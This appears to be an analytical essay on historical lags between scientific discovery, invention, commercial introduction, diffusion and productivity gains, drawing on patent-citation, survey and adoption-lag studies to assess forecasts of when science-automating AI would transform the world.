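# Historical lags from scientific discovery to technological and economic impact

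## What is the lag from discovery to impact, and why does it matter for AI forecasts?

The discovery-to-impact lag is the time between a scientific finding and a specified effect, such as the first product on sale, adoption by most potential users, or a measured gain in output or health. Historians and economists have studied these lags for electricity, semiconductors, drugs and many other technologies, and several famous ones lasted decades. The lag matters for AI forecasts because some forecasters focus on when AI will be able to do the work of scientists and engineers, expecting drastic change soon after. If discoveries normally take decades to have an impact, that change might come long after AI gains this ability.

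### The stages

Historians of technology often use three stages that the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter set out in the 1930s: invention, commercial introduction and diffusion. Schumpeter called the second stage "innovation", but that word has a much broader meaning in everyday speech. *Time for a Change* (Grubler 1997), an essay on how technologies spread, illustrates the stages with nuclear power. The invention came in 1942, when Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago demonstrated that a controlled chain reaction was feasible. Commercial introduction followed sixteen years later, when the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania began to generate commercial electricity. Diffusion then took decades, and after some forty years more than a hundred reactors supplied about 20 percent of American electricity.

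This sequence starts with a working device and stops with its spread. A lag that runs from science to economic effect needs one more stage at each end, which makes five:

1. Discovery: someone establishes a new fact about nature, or a theory that explains known facts.
2. Invention: someone makes the first working device, compound or process that relies on the finding.
3. Commercial introduction: the invention goes on sale or into regular use.
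4. Diffusion: the technology spreads among its potential users.
5. Measured gain: the effect shows up in statistics, such as output per hour of work or deaths from a disease.

The stages overlap, because engineers keep inventing long after the first sale, and most inventions never reach the third stage. Grubler's example is the steam locomotive, whose sparks set fire to forests and towns in the nineteenth-century United States. Inventors took out more than a thousand patents on devices to catch the sparks, but none solved the problem, which ended only when diesel and electric engines replaced steam. Those patents have no lag to measure. Any list of lags therefore includes only successes, and the average time they took is not the same as the expected wait for a new discovery.

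Diffusion has a characteristic shape. Uptake starts slowly, speeds up, then slows again as the technology nears the limit of its market. Grubler fits this S-shaped path with a logistic curve, which one can write as

$$y(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-b(t - t_m)}}$$

where $y$ is the amount in use at time $t$, $K$ is the ceiling, $t_m$ is the year of fastest growth and $b$ sets the steepness. He expresses the speed as $\Delta t$, the time the curve takes to climb from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling, which works out at $\ln 81 / b$. For the American canal network the ceiling is about 4,000 miles, the midpoint is 1835 and $\Delta t$ is 31 years. Measure the same curve from 1 to 99 percent and the answer is some sixty years, with no change at all in the canals.

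Economists who compare countries often use another measure, the adoption lag, which is the time from a technology's invention to its first use in a given country. England introduced the postage stamp in 1840, and a sample of 37 other states in Europe and the Americas took close to fifty years to follow. The adoption lag doesn't measure how much a country uses a technology after adopting it. When Grubler wrote, the United States had almost 600 cars per thousand people and Japan had about 300, though both countries had long had cars.

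### Where the clock starts and stops

The liquid crystal display, the flat screen in most monitors and televisions, shows how much the measured lag depends on the dates chosen. Friedrich Reinitzer observed a liquid crystalline phase, a state of matter between solid and liquid, in 1888, according to IEEE's *Liquid crystal displays*. The American company RCA announced the first display on 28 May 1968. It used an effect that Richard Williams had observed about five years earlier, in which a voltage makes the liquid crystal scatter light (Jones, 2018, *The fiftieth anniversary of the liquid crystal display*). Sharp released the first electronic calculator with such a display in 1973. Complex panels needed another invention, the amorphous silicon thin-film transistor, to switch individual pixels, and a British government laboratory built the first such panel in about 1980.

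Jones also mentions a patent that the Marconi company filed in 1936 on the electrical and optical behaviour of liquid crystals. That gives four defensible starting points and three defensible endpoints:

| Start | Years to RCA's display (1968) | Years to Sharp's calculator (1973) | Years to the first amorphous-silicon display (about 1980) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinitzer's observation (1888) | 80 | 85 | 92 |
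| Marconi's patent filing (1936) | 32 | 37 | 44 |
| Williams's observation (about 1963) | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| RCA's display (1968) | – | 5 | 12 |

The lag to a first commercial product was 85 years counting from 1888, or 5 years counting from 1968. Both figures are valid. The longer one shows how long basic knowledge can go without a large market, while a research manager who wants to know how long it takes to turn a working demonstration into a product would use the shorter one.

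The delays before and after the 1968 demonstration also had different causes. Before the 1960s, few people were trying to make displays from liquid crystals, which explains at least part of the long wait. After 1968, engineers were working towards a clear goal, and much of the difficulty lay in chemistry because the early materials were unstable. Even after the demonstration, Cyril Hilsum, the British physicist whose working party was comparing flat-screen technologies, wrote in August 1968 that "we are not optimistic about liquid crystals". His group recommended them sixteen months later, apparently after a late change of mind. Faster research might shorten the two delays by very different amounts, which is a reason to consider them separately.

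### Productivity and general-purpose technologies

To judge whether a technology has affected a whole economy, economists usually look at total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined inputs of labour and capital. They calculate TFP growth by subtracting the growth in combined inputs from the growth in output. Suppose a country's output grows by 3 percent in a year, while its capital (machines and buildings) grows by 3 percent and its hours of work by 1 percent. If capital earns a third of national income and labour two-thirds, the combined inputs have grown by $\tfrac{1}{3}\times 3 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 \approx 1.7$ percent. The remaining 1.3 percentage points of output growth are TFP growth. Economists interpret this remainder as technical progress, though it also includes data errors and changes in how intensively firms use their machines.

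A rise in TFP is a demanding endpoint for measuring a lag. A process that cuts costs by a tenth in an industry with 1 percent of the economy's output raises national TFP by about 0.1 percent, once. A drug that saves many lives may barely raise TFP, because the statistics measure what people produce and pay for. If TFP has not risen, that is strong evidence only that a discovery has not yet cut costs across a large part of the economy, and weak evidence that it has had no effect.

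A single technology can do that if many industries adopt it and build on it. Economists call this a general-purpose technology. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) describes it as widely used, open to continued technical improvement, and able to spur further innovation in the sectors that use it. The board's examples include steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the Internet, as well as the factory system and chemical engineering, which are mainly ways of organising work and knowledge.

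Much of the lag comes from waiting for further innovation. A car is of little use without surfaced roads, fuel and people who can drive, and Grubler finds that the American networks of roads and oil pipelines grew together. Complementary investment is the general name for the equipment, skills, reorganisation and further inventions that a technology needs before it pays off. Grubler expects diffusion to take longer the wider the change, from an improvement in one device to a change in whole families of technologies and the institutions around them. If he is right, the longest waits should be for the technologies that eventually affect an economy most.

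### The milestone that AI forecasters use

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), has given the AI debate two of its working definitions. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves so much to judgment, he added a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of these ways:

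- It can perform all the necessary functions of human scientists in developing a technology that "ultimately becomes widely credited" with driving such a transition.
- It can do, at roughly the cost of human workers, the jobs that in 2016 made up most full-time employment or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

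On the scientific route, AI counts as transformative because of a technology it is able to develop, and the credit for that technology may come much later. The definition, with the word "ultimately", puts no limit on the time in between.

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), then focused on one kind of AI that he thought could be transformative. He called it PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", and defined it as a system or collection of systems that can do essentially "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement". The arrival of such AI is the science-automation milestone. Karnofsky aimed to forecast the year in which someone develops transformative AI, and he argued that PASTA would more likely than not arrive this century. Such a forecast estimates when a capability will arrive,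 and reading it as the date at which the world changes adds an assumption about the lag between the two.

Karnofsky considers PASTA transformative because he thinks it would remove a bottleneck. New technology comes from minds having ideas, and the number of human minds grows slowly. Computers already help, but people still set the pace because computers cannot do every step. AI that could do every step would remove this limit, since it could copy itself and run the copies at different speeds. Some of its ideas would be ways to make more and better AI, which could then produce more ideas. Karnofsky thinks the result could be an explosion in the rate of scientific and technological advancement, leading quickly to technologies such as digital people (minds that run on computers).

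This argument is mainly about how fast ideas arrive, while the history of lags is largely about what happens to them afterwards. Even if everything Karnofsky says about the loop is right, it would still be unclear how fast its products would reach farms, hospitals and power grids.

His definition does cover some of the later stages, however. He refers to both scientific and technological advancement, and the tasks he imagines for such systems include "designing and critiquing blueprints and manufacturing processes" as well as writing academic papers. Of the five stages, PASTA covers discovery, invention and at least part of the engineering that comes before commercial introduction, so an AI that only made discoveries would not qualify. It is much less clear whether the definition also covers building the factory, obtaining the permit or persuading the customer.

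### The objection

The worry about lags can now take the form of an argument:

1. Scientific discoveries have typically taken decades to produce large effects on output, health or daily life. (Historical.)
2. AI that reaches the science-automation milestone would produce scientific discoveries. (About AI.)
3. Those discoveries would pass through invention, commercial introduction and diffusion about as slowly as earlier ones did. (About AI, by analogy with history.)
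4. Therefore the milestone could come decades before AI transforms the world. (Conclusion, about AI.)

The argument's third premise is easy to leave out, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Dates and statistics can test the historical premise if we specify the endpoint. They bear on the third premise only indirectly, through the causes of past delays. If inventions were delayed mainly because skilled people were few and busy, a large number of AI systems should shorten such delays. AI systems might help little if the delays came from waiting for old machinery to wear out, patients to complete a trial, or managers to change their habits.

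The conclusion's endpoint is also unclear, because "transforms the world" can mean several things. A jump in economic growth would require wide diffusion, whereas a devastating bioweapon, one of the dangers Karnofsky lists, would take an invention and someone willing to use it.

Karnofsky himself raises a related difficulty in *Weak point in "most important century"* (October 2021), where he asks what would follow if AI could automate only 99 percent of the work. It might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but fail to get regulatory clearance. Even complete automation might have to wait for the results of physical experiments. He concedes that even small bottlenecks like these could hold progress back a great deal, and that he has not shown how every step could go quickly.

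He replies that the extreme automation need only extend to a few activities, such as developing better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, each of which would help produce more of the others. He is responding to concerns about bottlenecks within research and development, whereas in the historical objection much of the delay comes after the research is done. But his reply is also somewhat relevant to that later delay, since robots that build solar panels and more robots would not have to wait for millions of households and firms to adopt them.

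## How long have lags been across many discoveries?

Average estimates of the lag from discovery to impact range from about three years to about thirty. Much of that spread comes from differences in the endpoint. Studies that match scientific papers to patents measure the lag up to the patent application, before there is anything to sell. Surveys of firms measure it up to the first sale, and productivity studies measure it up to the point when an industry gets more output from the same inputs. The starting point also varies.

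### Patents that cite papers

A patent application lists earlier work relevant to the invention, mostly older patents but also some scientific papers. The time between a cited paper's publication and the patent's filing is one measure of the lag. This method is useful because software can match millions of citations, far more than a historian could read.

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, of Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, built a citation network of nearly 5 million US patents and 32 million papers. *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (Madhusoodanan, 2017) explains how they measured distance in the network. A paper has distance 1 if a patent cites it directly, distance 2 if no patent cites it but a distance-1 paper does, and so on. Similarly, a patent has distance 1 if it cites a paper, and distance 2 if it cites no paper but cites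 a patent that does.

When a patent cited a paper directly, the patent application came about six years after the paper's publication on average. Indirect links, through a chain of citations, typically appeared within 20 years. Longer chains have longer lags because each step adds time. Suppose a mathematician publishes a theorem in 1980, a computer scientist uses it in a 1990 paper, and a firm files a patent in 1996 that cites only the 1990 paper. The lag is 6 years for the computer scientist's paper and 16 for the mathematician's. Patents were least likely to directly cite papers in mathematics, though the field had substantial indirect links to patents. A study of direct citations alone would therefore miss much of the influence of mathematics and the long lags involved.

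Four out of five papers with at least one citation were linked to a later patent through some chain of citations. Direct links are much rarer. Ke (2018), in *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research*, reports that Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones found them for 1.41 million of 32 million papers (4.4 percent), and finds a similar share (4 percent) among biomedical papers. The six-year average therefore describes fewer than one paper in twenty. The four-fifths figure also needs some caution, because a patent may not have drawn at all on a paper three citations back. Benjamin Jones concluded that discoveries pay off "in a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years in the future". That seems a fair reading of the dates if "paying off" means only having a traceable link to a patent.

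Other citation studies give quite different averages. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, puts the average lag from a paper to its first patent citation at 10 years. *Assessing the Influence of ERC-funded Research on Patented Inventions* (Munari, Righi and colleagues, 2022) found 34,513 patent applications citing papers that resulted from 6,671 grants by the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of frontier research. The average gap between paper and filing was 3.69 years, though the same report also gives 3.07 years for what looks like the same quantity.

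Much of the difference is probably an effect of how long each group could watch. The ERC grants started between 2007 and 2016, and patent offices keep most applications secret for 18 months, so the patent data thin out after 2018. If an inventor picks up a 2012 paper in 2030, that lag of 18 years cannot be in the sample. Statisticians call this truncation, and its size is easy to work out for an idealised case. Suppose papers appear at a steady rate over $W$ years, the data stop at the end of those $W$ years, and true lags run evenly from zero to some maximum longer than $W$. A lag of $\ell$ years is then visible only for papers from the first $W-\ell$ years, and the average visible lag is

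$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{\int_0^W \ell\,(W-\ell)\,d\ell}{\int_0^W (W-\ell)\,d\ell} = \frac{W}{3}.$$

If papers appeared at a steady rate and true lags were spread evenly from 0 to 20 years, averaging 10, a ten-year window would show an average lag of only 3.3 years. Neither assumption holds for the ERC papers, but a window of that length would give roughly the ERC's 3.7 years even if true lags were much longer, so the ERC figure is weak evidence against WIPO's. The grant data also show signs that the window missed later citations, since 61 percent of grants that started in 2009 had a citing patent, compared with 26 percent of those that started in 2016.

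The two averages also give papers different weights. Munari and colleagues averaged over patent applications, so a paper that many patents cite counts many times, whereas WIPO averaged over papers. If nine patents cite one paper after 3 years and a single patent cites another after 20, the average over citations is 4.7 years, while the average wait for a first citation is 11.5 years. The samples also differ, since ERC grants go to a select group of researchers, while WIPO draws on a catalogue of 474 million scholarly works.

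Even the choice of patent date or type of average can change a measured lag by years. In the biomedical sample, patent citations trailed citations from other papers by a median of six years for most papers, but Ke dates each patent from its issue, so the lag includes the time examiners took. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) measured the lag until a citation in another scientific paper, and found that science took about three years to pass between universities, or between firms and universities. It relied mainly on the most frequent lag, which a few very long waits don't change, though they would raise the mean.

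### Firm surveys

A patent may never become a product, so it helps to survey firms directly. *Academic research and industrial innovation* (Mansfield, 1991) surveyed the top research executives of 76 major American firms, randomly sampled from seven manufacturing industries, about the products and processes their firms introduced between 1975 and 1985. They reported that, without recent academic research, about 11 percent of the new products and 9 percent of the new processes could not have been developed or would have been delayed by at least a year.

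The mean time from academic finding to first commercial introduction was 7.0 years for these innovations. Industry averages ranged from 4.2 years for instruments to 8.8 for drugs and 9.8 for metals, though the metals figure comes from only a handful of firms. Lags were longer in bigger firms, by about four and a half months for each extra billion dollars of annual sales. Mansfield thought development often takes longer in a large organisation.

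Two of Mansfield's rules shortened the lags he measured. First, if a product needed several findings, he started the clock at the last of them. A product that went on sale in 1977 and needed findings from 1950, 1962 and 1970 would have a lag of 7 years by this rule, but 27 if the clock started at the first finding. Second, he counted only research from the 15 years before the product's introduction, and some people in the drug industry objected that academic work often takes longer than that to be used. This cap hardly mattered for Mansfield's purpose, which was to estimate the financial return on research, because distant benefits add little to that return. At an interest rate of 20 percent, a dollar twenty years away is worth about 3 cents today. The cap matters more for measuring the lag itself. Lags spread evenly between 0 and 15 years would average 7.5, which is close to his result,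 so that result may partly reflect the cap.

An earlier study by Gellman, which Mansfield cites, is somewhat reassuring. It covered innovations from 1953 to 1973 and had no 15-year cap, and the average lag for innovations from academic research was 7.2 years. But only about 7 percent of Gellman's 121 innovations in Mansfield's industries came from inventions conceived at universities, so the average is presumably based on few cases. Mansfield later repeated his survey with 77 firms and found a shorter lag for 1986–94, according to AcaWiki's *Academic research and industrial innovation*.

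The executives also estimated that, without the academic work, their products would have arrived at least nine years later on average. Industrial researchers often had little reason to do that work themselves, because firms could not easily keep the benefits. So a finding can take seven years to reach the market and still make a product available more than seven years sooner.

### When research raises productivity

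Economists who want to know when research makes an industry more productive usually can't follow single discoveries. They compare two long series, one for research and one for productivity, and estimate how far the second trails the first. A simple version of the model is

$$\ln A_t = c + \sum_{s=0}^{L} w_s R_{t-s} + \text{other influences}$$

where $A_t$ is TFP in year $t$, $R_{t-s}$ is the amount of research done $s$ years earlier, $w_s$ is the effect of research after $s$ years, and $L$ is the longest lag that the economist allows. The weights $w_s$ should start near zero while the research is still under way, climb as producers adopt the results, and fall as newer knowledge replaces them.

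Adams (1990), in *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, built measures of accumulated academic science and tested how well they explained productivity in manufacturing industries. Academic research that an industry absorbed itself affected the industry's productivity roughly 20 years after the research appeared. The lag was about 10 years for academic technology, which is closer to application, and about 30 years for science that reached an industry through other industries.

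The 30-year figure looks the least reliable of the three because Adams used American data from 1949 to 1983, a period only slightly longer than the lag itself. Comparing many industries helps, but the same wars, booms and oil shocks affected them all. The rough size of the estimates is more credible than the differences between them.

Agriculture has longer records. Alston, Pardey and Ruttan (2008), in *Research Lags Revisited*, related farm productivity in American states between 1949 and 2002 to federal and state spending since 1890 on agricultural research and advice to farmers. This let them look for effects almost sixty years after the money was spent. They found support for a lag that is much longer than economists usually assume for industrial research, and that has a different shape.

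Economists assume the lag's shape because it is hard to estimate. Research budgets tend to change gradually, so spending ten years ago and spending twelve years ago rise and fall almost together, and a regression has trouble telling their effects apart. Zvi Griliches, a pioneer of this kind of study, therefore advised economists in 1979 to choose the shape from prior knowledge and not expect the data "to answer such fine questions". Many also choose the maximum length, $L$. If $L$ is 15 years and most of the effect comes after 20, no amount of data will reveal it. Alston and colleagues object that economists rarely test these choices, although the results can depend heavily on them.

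The history of American farming loosely fits a long lag. Federal and state governments spent $1.12 million on agricultural research in 1889, but corn yields barely changed until the mid-1930s. They then grew by 3 percent a year from 1936 to 2005. Total factor productivity in farming also grew slowly until 1935, then by 1.87 percent a year until 2002. This gap of nearly half a century is too simple a measure of the lag, because early budgets were tiny and plant breeders were only beginning to use the laws of heredity around 1900. Research also helped while yields were flat. Pests and diseases evolved and farming moved into new regions, so a stream of new varieties was needed just to keep yields from falling, and productivity statistics don't show losses that were prevented.

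It is also unclear how far the farm results apply outside agriculture. A crop variety that does well in one climate and soil may do badly in another, and breeders have to wait for plants to grow. Alston and colleagues still think their findings are relevant to industrial research. They argue that new ideas build on an accumulated stock of old ones, in agriculture and well beyond it, and that this keeps early research productive for a very long time.

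### Tracing innovations backwards

Historians can also start from a finished technology and look for the research behind it. Each case takes a lot of work, so the samples are small. According to Mansfield, the US Defense Department's Project Hindsight covered about 20 weapons systems, and the US National Science Foundation's TRACES covered five major innovations. The researcher also has to decide how far back to go, a choice that changed the measured lag for the liquid crystal display by decades.

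The lag is easier to measure for genetically modified crops because regulators record when they approve each one. WIPO estimates that the average time from discovery to regulatory approval is about 16.5 years, more than twice Mansfield's average. Regulation explains only part of the extra time, since developers must also adapt each crop to local soils, climates and pests.

The table sets the estimates side by side.

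| Study | Sample | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | Scientific papers from US universities and firms | Publication | Citation in a later paper | About 3 years (most frequent) |
| Munari and colleagues | 34,513 patent applications citing ERC research | Publication | Patent filing | 3.7 years (mean) |
| Munari and colleagues | The same applications | First ERC funding | Patent filing | 5.6 years (mean) |
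| Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, in Madhusoodanan | 5 million US patents, 32 million papers | Publication | Patent application | About 6 years (mean) if direct; typically within 20 if indirect |
| Ke | 919,000 biomedical papers that US patents cite | Citations from papers | Citations from issued patents | 6 years (median) |
| WIPO | Papers that patents cite | Publication | First patent citation | 10 years (mean) |
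| Mansfield | 76 US firms, 1975–85 | Last academic finding needed | Commercial introduction | 7.0 years (mean, capped at 15) |
| WIPO | Genetically modified crops | Discovery | Regulatory approval | 16.5 years (mean) |
| Adams | US manufacturing industries, 1949–83 | Appearance of academic research | Industry productivity | About 20 years; 10 for academic technology, 30 through other industries |
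| Alston and colleagues | US farming by state, 1949–2002 | Public research spending | Farm productivity | Much longer than industrial studies usually assume |

Lags from separate rows of the table can't meaningfully be added or subtracted, because they come from different research and follow different rules. For example, Mansfield's products reach the market after 7 years, while WIPO's papers take 10 years to be cited in a patent. Combining the two figures would suggest that products precede the patents behind them, which isn't normally the case.

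### Failures, citations and starting dates

Except for the productivity estimates, every lag in the table is an average over successes and leaves out research that led nowhere. Patents had cited only 7.5 percent of the ERC papers by the time of the count. If, for example, only 10 in every 100 discoveries ever find a use, after 20 years on average, then tracing products back to their discoveries will give an average lag of 20 years. But a new discovery will have at most a one in ten chance of being in use after 20 years.

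This omission is a serious problem for a funder who wants to know what to expect from one project. It matters less to someone asking when a large and steady body of research starts to have effects, because those effects come from the successes, so their timing is roughly the right thing to measure. The productivity studies avoid the problem because their research totals include the failures.

Truncation lowers the average measured lag in any sample that includes recent research, because the slow successes aren't in it yet. It also makes recent lags look shorter than old ones, even if lags haven't changed.

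Measuring lags through the papers that patents cite also misses some very fast cases. ERC researchers reported 1,550 patent applications as direct results of their projects, but only 337 of them cited earlier papers from the same project. Munari and colleagues suspect that the teams filed for patents before publishing, because publication can destroy the novelty that a patent requires.

A citation is also an imperfect sign that an inventor used the research. US law requires applicants to disclose relevant earlier work they know of, and patent examiners can add references themselves, so a cited paper may have played no part in the invention. Inventors also use research without citing it. If these errors are unrelated to a paper's age, they make the average lag less precise but don't shift it much. However, it seems quite likely that inventors stop citing science once it is familiar enough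 to be in textbooks. Citations would then miss old discoveries when they are most widely used, and the measured lags would be too short.

The length of a lag depends on the chosen start date, and better data cannot settle that choice. For the same ERC patents, the average lag is 3.7 years from publication and 5.6 from the first funding. These figures are fairly close because both dates belong to the same project. The lag is much longer when counted from the earlier work the project drew on. Mansfield accepted that the total investment behind a finding may have extended "over decades or centuries", but he left it out because policymakers can only decide about next year's research. His choice makes sense for budgeting, but a historian asking how long quantum theory took to change the economy needs an earlier start date.

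### What range survives for each endpoint

A reasonable range for the average lag between a paper and a patent that cites it directly is four to ten years. The upper half of that range is more reliable because the lowest figure comes from the shortest time window. Research that reaches patents only through other papers commonly takes one or two decades to do so. These figures cover only the minority of papers that patents ever cite.

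Industry averages for the lag to commercial introduction range from about four to ten years. They cover products that needed recent academic research and count from the last finding that made each product possible, so they are best read as the time firms take to turn nearly sufficient knowledge into something they can sell. The average can be much longer where biology and regulation determine the pace of development, as with genetically modified crops, which took an average of 16.5 years to reach approval. None of these figures sets an upper limit on the lag from a fundamental discovery.

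There is less evidence on how long discoveries take to reach wide use. According to WIPO, genetically modified cotton took roughly ten years to cover 80 percent of cotton land in the United States and five years in South Africa, partly because approval was simpler there. Adding the American figure to the average wait for approval gives more than 25 years from discovery to wide use, though this combines an average for all genetically modified crops with the history of one. Clean energy technologies have typically taken decades to reach even 1 percent of their market.

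The lag before a measured gain in an industry's productivity is plausibly 10 to 30 years, and about 20 for academic science. These estimates come from a few American studies that relied on strong assumptions about the shape of the lag, and the agricultural work suggests that the usual assumptions make the estimates too short. The claim that discoveries take decades to have large effects is therefore reasonably well supported for productivity gains. The surveys suggest a lag closer to one decade for a first product, provided that most of the underlying science is already in place.

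## Have lags become shorter?

The claim that lags are shrinking is at least sixty years old. In *An investigation of the rate of development and diffusion of technology*, a study for the US government's commission on automation, Lynn (1966) looked at plastics, electronics, drugs and metals such as aluminium and titanium, and concluded that development times had already fallen sharply. Better data now support the claim for the time between a technology's invention and its first use in other countries. There is much less evidence on the time from discovery to invention, and some of it contradicts the claim.

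Lynn's conclusion is hard to trust because of truncation, the same problem that affects patent citations. If lags from discovery to market were always spread evenly between 0 and 40 years, a study in 1966 would find an average of 20 years for discoveries from 1900 but only 10 for those from 1946. Sorting products by the year they went on sale avoids truncation, but a surge in research after the war would still have made lags look shorter, because more of the discoveries available to industry would have been recent.

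### Inferring the date of first use

National statistics often start years after a technology arrives, so economists have worked out a way to infer the date from later data. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* plots landline phone calls, relative to total output, for six countries from the United States to Burkina Faso. The six curves look roughly like a single curve moved sideways and up or down. The sideways shift reflects when telephones arrived, and the vertical shift reflects how intensively the country uses them. In a simplified form the curve is

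$$y_t = \beta_1 + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 \ln(t - \tau - D)$$

where $y_t$ is the logarithm of the amount in use (or produced) in year $t$, $\tau$ is the year of invention and $D$ is the country's adoption lag. The last logarithm rises steeply just after the technology arrives and then flattens. It grows by about 0.2 a year five years after arrival, but only by about 0.02 a year after fifty. The bend in the curve therefore indicates how long a country has had the technology, even if nobody recorded the first telephone.

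Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, applied this method to 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention (45 in the version published in 2010). Because this average includes many poor countries, it is much longer than the lag in the country that first used the technology.

The method depends on real curves having the assumed shape, and it can give absurd answers. When economists at WIPO extended the work, they discarded estimates that were too imprecise or that put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. This left only 57 percent of their 2,233 pairs of countries and technologies.

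### The fall from 50 years to 15

The WIPO extension covers 31 technologies and 139 countries, and adds solar power, wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile networks to the older data. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) found an average adoption lag of 41 years. Its abstract reports that the lag fell "from 50 years (pre-1950) to 15 years (post-2000)".

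The second of these figures doesn't match the paper's detailed results. Only two technologies in the sample date from after 2000, 3G and 4G networks, and their lags average about 5 years. The average lag across all the country estimates is about 55 years for technologies invented before 1950 and 16 or 17 years for those invented since. So the abstract's figures look more like a comparison of inventions before and after 1950, though lags fell a great deal in either case.

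| Technology | Start of the clock | Countries | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail passenger travel | 1825 | 32 | 78 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 73 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 60 | 39 |
| Oxygen steelmaking | 1950 | 35 | 14 |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 24 | 14 |
| Solar power | 1954, first silicon cell | 35 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 63 | 14 |
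| Electric cars | 1973, General Motors prototype | 21 | 37 |
| Wind power | 1978, first reliable multi-megawatt turbine | 32 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 43 | 6 |
| 2G mobile networks | 1991, launch in Finland | 23 | 8 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001, launch in Japan | 43 | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009, launch in Norway | 32 | 2 |

Fink and colleagues also fitted a trend line to all the lags and found that they shorten by about 1.1 percent with each later year of invention, or by two-thirds over a century. The fall was steeper in developing economies, where the fitted lag dropped from 94 years for an invention of 1820 to 19 years for one of 1950. It also fell in advanced economies, from 39 years to 16, but much of the overall shortening came from poorer countries catching up.

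### Is it only digital products?

Generative AI reached users in virtually every country within days of ChatGPT's release, and WIPO attributes this speed to the internet already being in place. If the whole fall in lags came from products delivered over existing networks, we could infer little from it about lags for factories or power stations.

Average lags more than halved after 1950, even excluding digital products. The 18 technologies invented before 1950 have an average lag of 58 years, compared with 25 years for the seven non-digital technologies invented since. The six digital ones (personal computers, cellphones, the Internet and the three mobile generations) average 8.5 years, counting each technology once.

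The seven are a mixed group, however. Oxygen steelmaking and three kinds of surgery (kidney transplants, liver transplants and heart surgery) took between 13 and 19 years, whereas wind power, electric cars and solar power took 23, 37 and 56. The surgical estimates cover only 16 to 24 countries each, probably richer ones on the whole, which would make their lags look short. But oxygen steelmaking and surgery may also have spread quickly because existing steel companies and hospitals could adopt them, while electric cars need chargers and more grid capacity. Lags may therefore depend on whether a technology can use existing infrastructure, skills and organisations, as digital products often can.

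Household goods fit this explanation. WIPO describes a study by Christophe Van den Bulte of 31 electrical products that went on sale in the United States between 1923 and 1996. In the middle of the century, a product could take more than a decade to go from limited use to near saturation. By the 1980s, that time had roughly halved. Van den Bulte attributes this partly to higher incomes, low unemployment and infrastructure that already existed or was quick to build, such as broadcast networks for radio and television. The study is useful because it covers spread within one country and many of the products were not digital. But almost all of them presumably ran on household wiring that earlier generations had paid for.

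The contrast between mobile networks and clean energy also arises partly because their lags start at different stages of development. The lag for each mobile generation starts at its commercial launch, after the years of engineering that produced it. For solar power it starts at the first silicon cell, in 1954, and for electric cars at a prototype. WIPO reproduces International Energy Agency dates that put solar power's market introduction in 1983. If the lag started then, it would average 27 years instead of 56. That is still much longer than for 4G, but the gap would be about half as large.

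The estimated lags may also depend on when the data begin. The electric car data begin in 2010, 37 years after the prototype, and the average estimated lag is also 37 years, with very little variation between countries. Electric cars may really have arrived in many countries at about that time, or the estimates may just reflect when the records start.

### Which slow technologies are missing?

The WIPO sample includes only major technologies that both rich and poor countries have widely adopted. This makes recent lags look shorter than they are, because a slow invention from 1825 has had two centuries to qualify, while an invention from 2005 that is still rare everywhere can't be included. Truncation adds to this bias. The data for 4G end in 2023, so no lag can exceed 14 years, and countries still without 4G would have no recorded lag.

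The evidence that lags have recently been shortening faster is weak. Fink and colleagues estimate that, among inventions since 1990, adoption lags were 5.7 percent shorter for each later year of invention, about six times the earlier rate. But the only inventions since 1990 in their data are 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. These are successive versions of one technology, and each could use much of the equipment, customer base and business organisation built up for the one before. The estimates for 2G also come from only 23 of the 110 countries with data, because the rest failed the quality checks.

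The evidence for a long-run fall is stronger. It covers many kinds of technology over two centuries, and truncation can't explain why inventions from the 1950s and 1960s, such as oxygen steelmaking and liver transplants, spread faster than most nineteenth-century ones. A cautious reading is that adoption lags fell by at least half between the nineteenth century and the late twentieth, and that the pace since 2000 is known only for mobile networks.

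### First use and intensity of use

An adoption lag ends at first use, which even the researchers who study these lags sometimes confuse with wide use. In *Does technology spread faster than ever before?*, a short article for general readers, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) write that 4G "has spread globally in just 2 years". But 2 years is the average lag to estimated first use in 32 countries, which is far short of global spread.

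Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, therefore extended the earlier model, using the vertical shift of each country's curve to measure how intensively it used a technology. In their account, a country can get a technology early and still use little of it, because of barriers to adoption or distortions that affect particular industries. For most of the past two centuries, new technologies reached poor countries sooner and sooner, but the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries used them grew wider. Using the longer data, Fink and colleagues find that the relative intensity of use in developing economies fell by 0.29 percent for each year later that a technology was invented, up to 1990, or by about a quarter over a century.

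Their headline figure is that developing economies use technologies at 53 percent of the intensity of advanced ones. This seems too high, because the average behind it includes the advanced economies. Excluding them gives about 43 percent.

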